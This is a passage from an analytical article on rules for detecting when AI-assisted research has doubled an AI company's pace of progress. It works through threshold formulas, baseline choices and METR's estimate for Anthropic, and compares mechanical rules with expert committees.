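Here C is a model's score and t is its release date. The older model must be one of the company's own record-setters, released at least three months before the new one. The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, the slope of its baseline trend.

Anterola and colleagues applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from a chart in Anthropic's system card for the model. Mythos scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4, so the ratio was 2.7. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos, the ratio was 3.3, well short of 5.

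Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold. A jump of that size would have been enough, whatever happened next, because the rule averages progress between two models. The three-month minimum therefore doesn't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Requiring progress to reach five times its old pace makes false alarms rare. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the ratio of new pace to old over three months has a standard error of about 0.7. Steady progress would then appear to double in pace about 7% of the time, but would almost never appear to quintuple. However, a company could run at four times its old pace indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

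Anterola and colleagues defend the proposal as a conservative minimum. They add that it is backward-looking, because a company achieves a model's gains before that model can help with research, so progress may speed up further once the model starts helping.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Anterola and colleagues insist on measuring the baseline trend over a fixed period. If that period keeps moving forward, a steady acceleration raises the baseline rate along with the current rate, and the ratio of the two may never reach the threshold.

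Suppose the rate of progress starts at 10 points a year and rises by 30% every year:

| Year | Points a year | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

If the rate of progress grows 30% a year, an analyst who compares each year's rate with the previous year's always gets a ratio of 1.3 and never reports a doubling. Compared with a fixed baseline of year 0, the rate has more than doubled by year 3. Using the average of all earlier years as the baseline is a compromise, but the ratio then doesn't pass 2 until year 5.

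The choice of fixed period matters too. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018–2024, which Anthropic's policy used until early 2026, or 2024 alone, which OpenAI uses. The longer period should give a more precise slope, although the ECI has few models from before 2023. Progress sped up in 2024, so the shorter period probably gives a higher slope and makes the threshold harder to cross.

Epoch AI revises old scores, so analysts should fix the dates of the baseline rather than its value in points, and recalculate both rates for each new vintage of the data. A fixed baseline becomes less useful for finding later turning points. Once progress has doubled for good, the ratio stays above 2, so an analyst has to compare the new rate with the one just before it to detect the next change.

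### How four choices change the verdict

METR estimates a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Whether this counts as a doubling depends on the rule.

METR compared the new pace with a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025. On the public ECI, Anthropic improved by about 11 points a year from July 2023 to June 2024, compared with 13 in METR's baseline period. If AECI shows the same difference, the ratio of the new pace to the baseline rises to 2.2 when the earlier period is used. If METR's baseline is instead raised by 20%, to allow for unusually slow progress before October 2025, the ratio falls to 1.6.

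The second baseline in Anthropic's policy could raise the threshold much further. Zinner reports that in August the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup. If those faster months count as extended progress without significant AI contributions, progress would have to double from their pace. If that pace were 1.5 times the old rate, for instance, the threshold would be 3 times the old rate.

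The rule could require a faster pace to last for a minimum period, to guard against jumps that fade. Forecasting AI Futures warned in the spring that the gain at Mythos might be temporary if it came from an unusually large amount of training compute. The faster pace had lasted about a year when METR reported, which satisfies a three-month or twelve-month minimum but not a two-year one. But if the acceleration is real and the pace has doubled, a one-year wait allows two years' worth of progress at the old rate before any duty begins.

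A rule that requires a doubling could apply to the point estimate or to the lower bound. The estimate of 1.9 falls just short of 2, and the lower bound of 1.5 falls well short. If the interval kept its proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower bound passed 2. A cautious regulator might instead use the upper bound, and act unless a doubling could be ruled out.

A more principled rule would weigh how bad each kind of error is. Reading METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Declaring a doubling then makes sense if missing a real one would be at least 1.5 times as bad as declaring one that hasn't happened.

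METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which comfortably meets Anthropic's condition that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. A stricter rule could count only AI's share, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. If the rule also required AI to do the work alone, the condition would clearly not be met. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

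| Rule | Figure compared | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of at least 2 | 1.9 | No, narrowly |
| Lower bound of at least 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Upper bound of at least 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Estimate of at least 2, against July 2023 to June 2024 | 2.2 | Yes |
| The same, sustained for two years | 2.2 so far | Not before October 2027 |
| Estimate of at least 2, against a baseline 20% higher | 1.6 | No |
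| Estimate of at least 2, counting only AI's share | 1.7 | No |
| Five times the trend for three months | 1.9 | No, even at the upper bound |

The hardest condition to check is that AI caused the speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it has lasted. This suggests by elimination that AI is the cause, but most of METR's direct evidence is redacted. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research benchmarks are also accelerating, and whether the growth of training or experimental compute has changed.

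They also argue for acting on the rate of progress even when the cause is uncertain, since faster progress increases the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses whatever its cause. This is a good reason to leave cause out of a rule that triggers precautions. Cause still matters for forecasting, because better AI can speed up the research that produces its successor, while a surge in hiring eventually ends.

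### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's answer changed within three months. In August, it reported that its pace had not yet doubled, while METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

After METR's October assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted by thezvi). The policy's definition of doubling gives her view some support. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year appeared to match its progress over the previous two.

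Anthropic's position shifted in the documents it filed for its planned stock-market listing. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain.

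These statements are compatible because they answer different questions. The July judgement concerned models that already existed, Cotra's concerned Anthropic's pace by October, and the November filing concerned the pace that Anthropic expects. Its policy allows all of this, since the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to that.)

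It makes sense for a safety rule to count expected acceleration, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. But a declaration based on a forecast can't date a turning point. Outsiders can't test Anthropic's declaration, because the company did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted.

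### A rule or a committee

A mechanical rule can give an answer as soon as a model's score is available. Anyone with the Mythos system card could have calculated the ratio of 2.7 that day. By contrast, the NBER's committee takes about seven months on average to announce a peak, and METR's assessment took eleven weeks and came out thirteen months after the acceleration it describes. But a rule that waits for a reliable slope loses much of this speed advantage, because it may need about a year of new records.

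Rules are easier to manipulate because companies know exactly what the rules measure. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. Against their baseline of 16.4 points a year, a model that gains 25 points in 100 days has a ratio of 5.6, and holding it back for three weeks lowers the ratio to 4.6. Using the date training finished would prevent this, but an outside auditor would have to verify the date. Forecasting AI Futures raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's scores compared with Epoch AI's.

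A committee can notice such tricks and ask for better data, but the company may control what committee members see and publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Members may also disagree, and nobody can measure the committee's false alarm rate.

The strongest reason to have a committee is that it can examine private data. The ECI's public scores don't cover models that laboratories haven't released, and they don't explain why progress has sped up. Experts, unlike a mechanical rule, can also reject a company's argument without rejecting its conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found the evidence presented inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. But other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, led METR to agree that the risk was very low.

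A committee doesn't have to depend on an invitation. thezvi supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the full METR report. Short of that, governments could require companies to give a standing committee their internal scores and completion dates.

The argument for a mechanical rule is that it commits a company to act. A company deciding whether its own duties have begun has a reason to wait for more evidence, and it can always find some ambiguity to justify waiting. A rule agreed in advance removes that option, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it.

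The best arrangement is probably a rule that starts the process and a committee that can overrule it. Suppose the rule required a review and the less burdensome precautions once the estimated ratio reached 1.5. That would have happened by late September 2026, when Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. The committee would then have a fixed time to examine the private data, and the remaining precautions would begin unless it found a false alarm. It could also act earlier if evidence from unreleased models justified it. Dating the turning point could wait for several more models, since no precaution would depend on the date.
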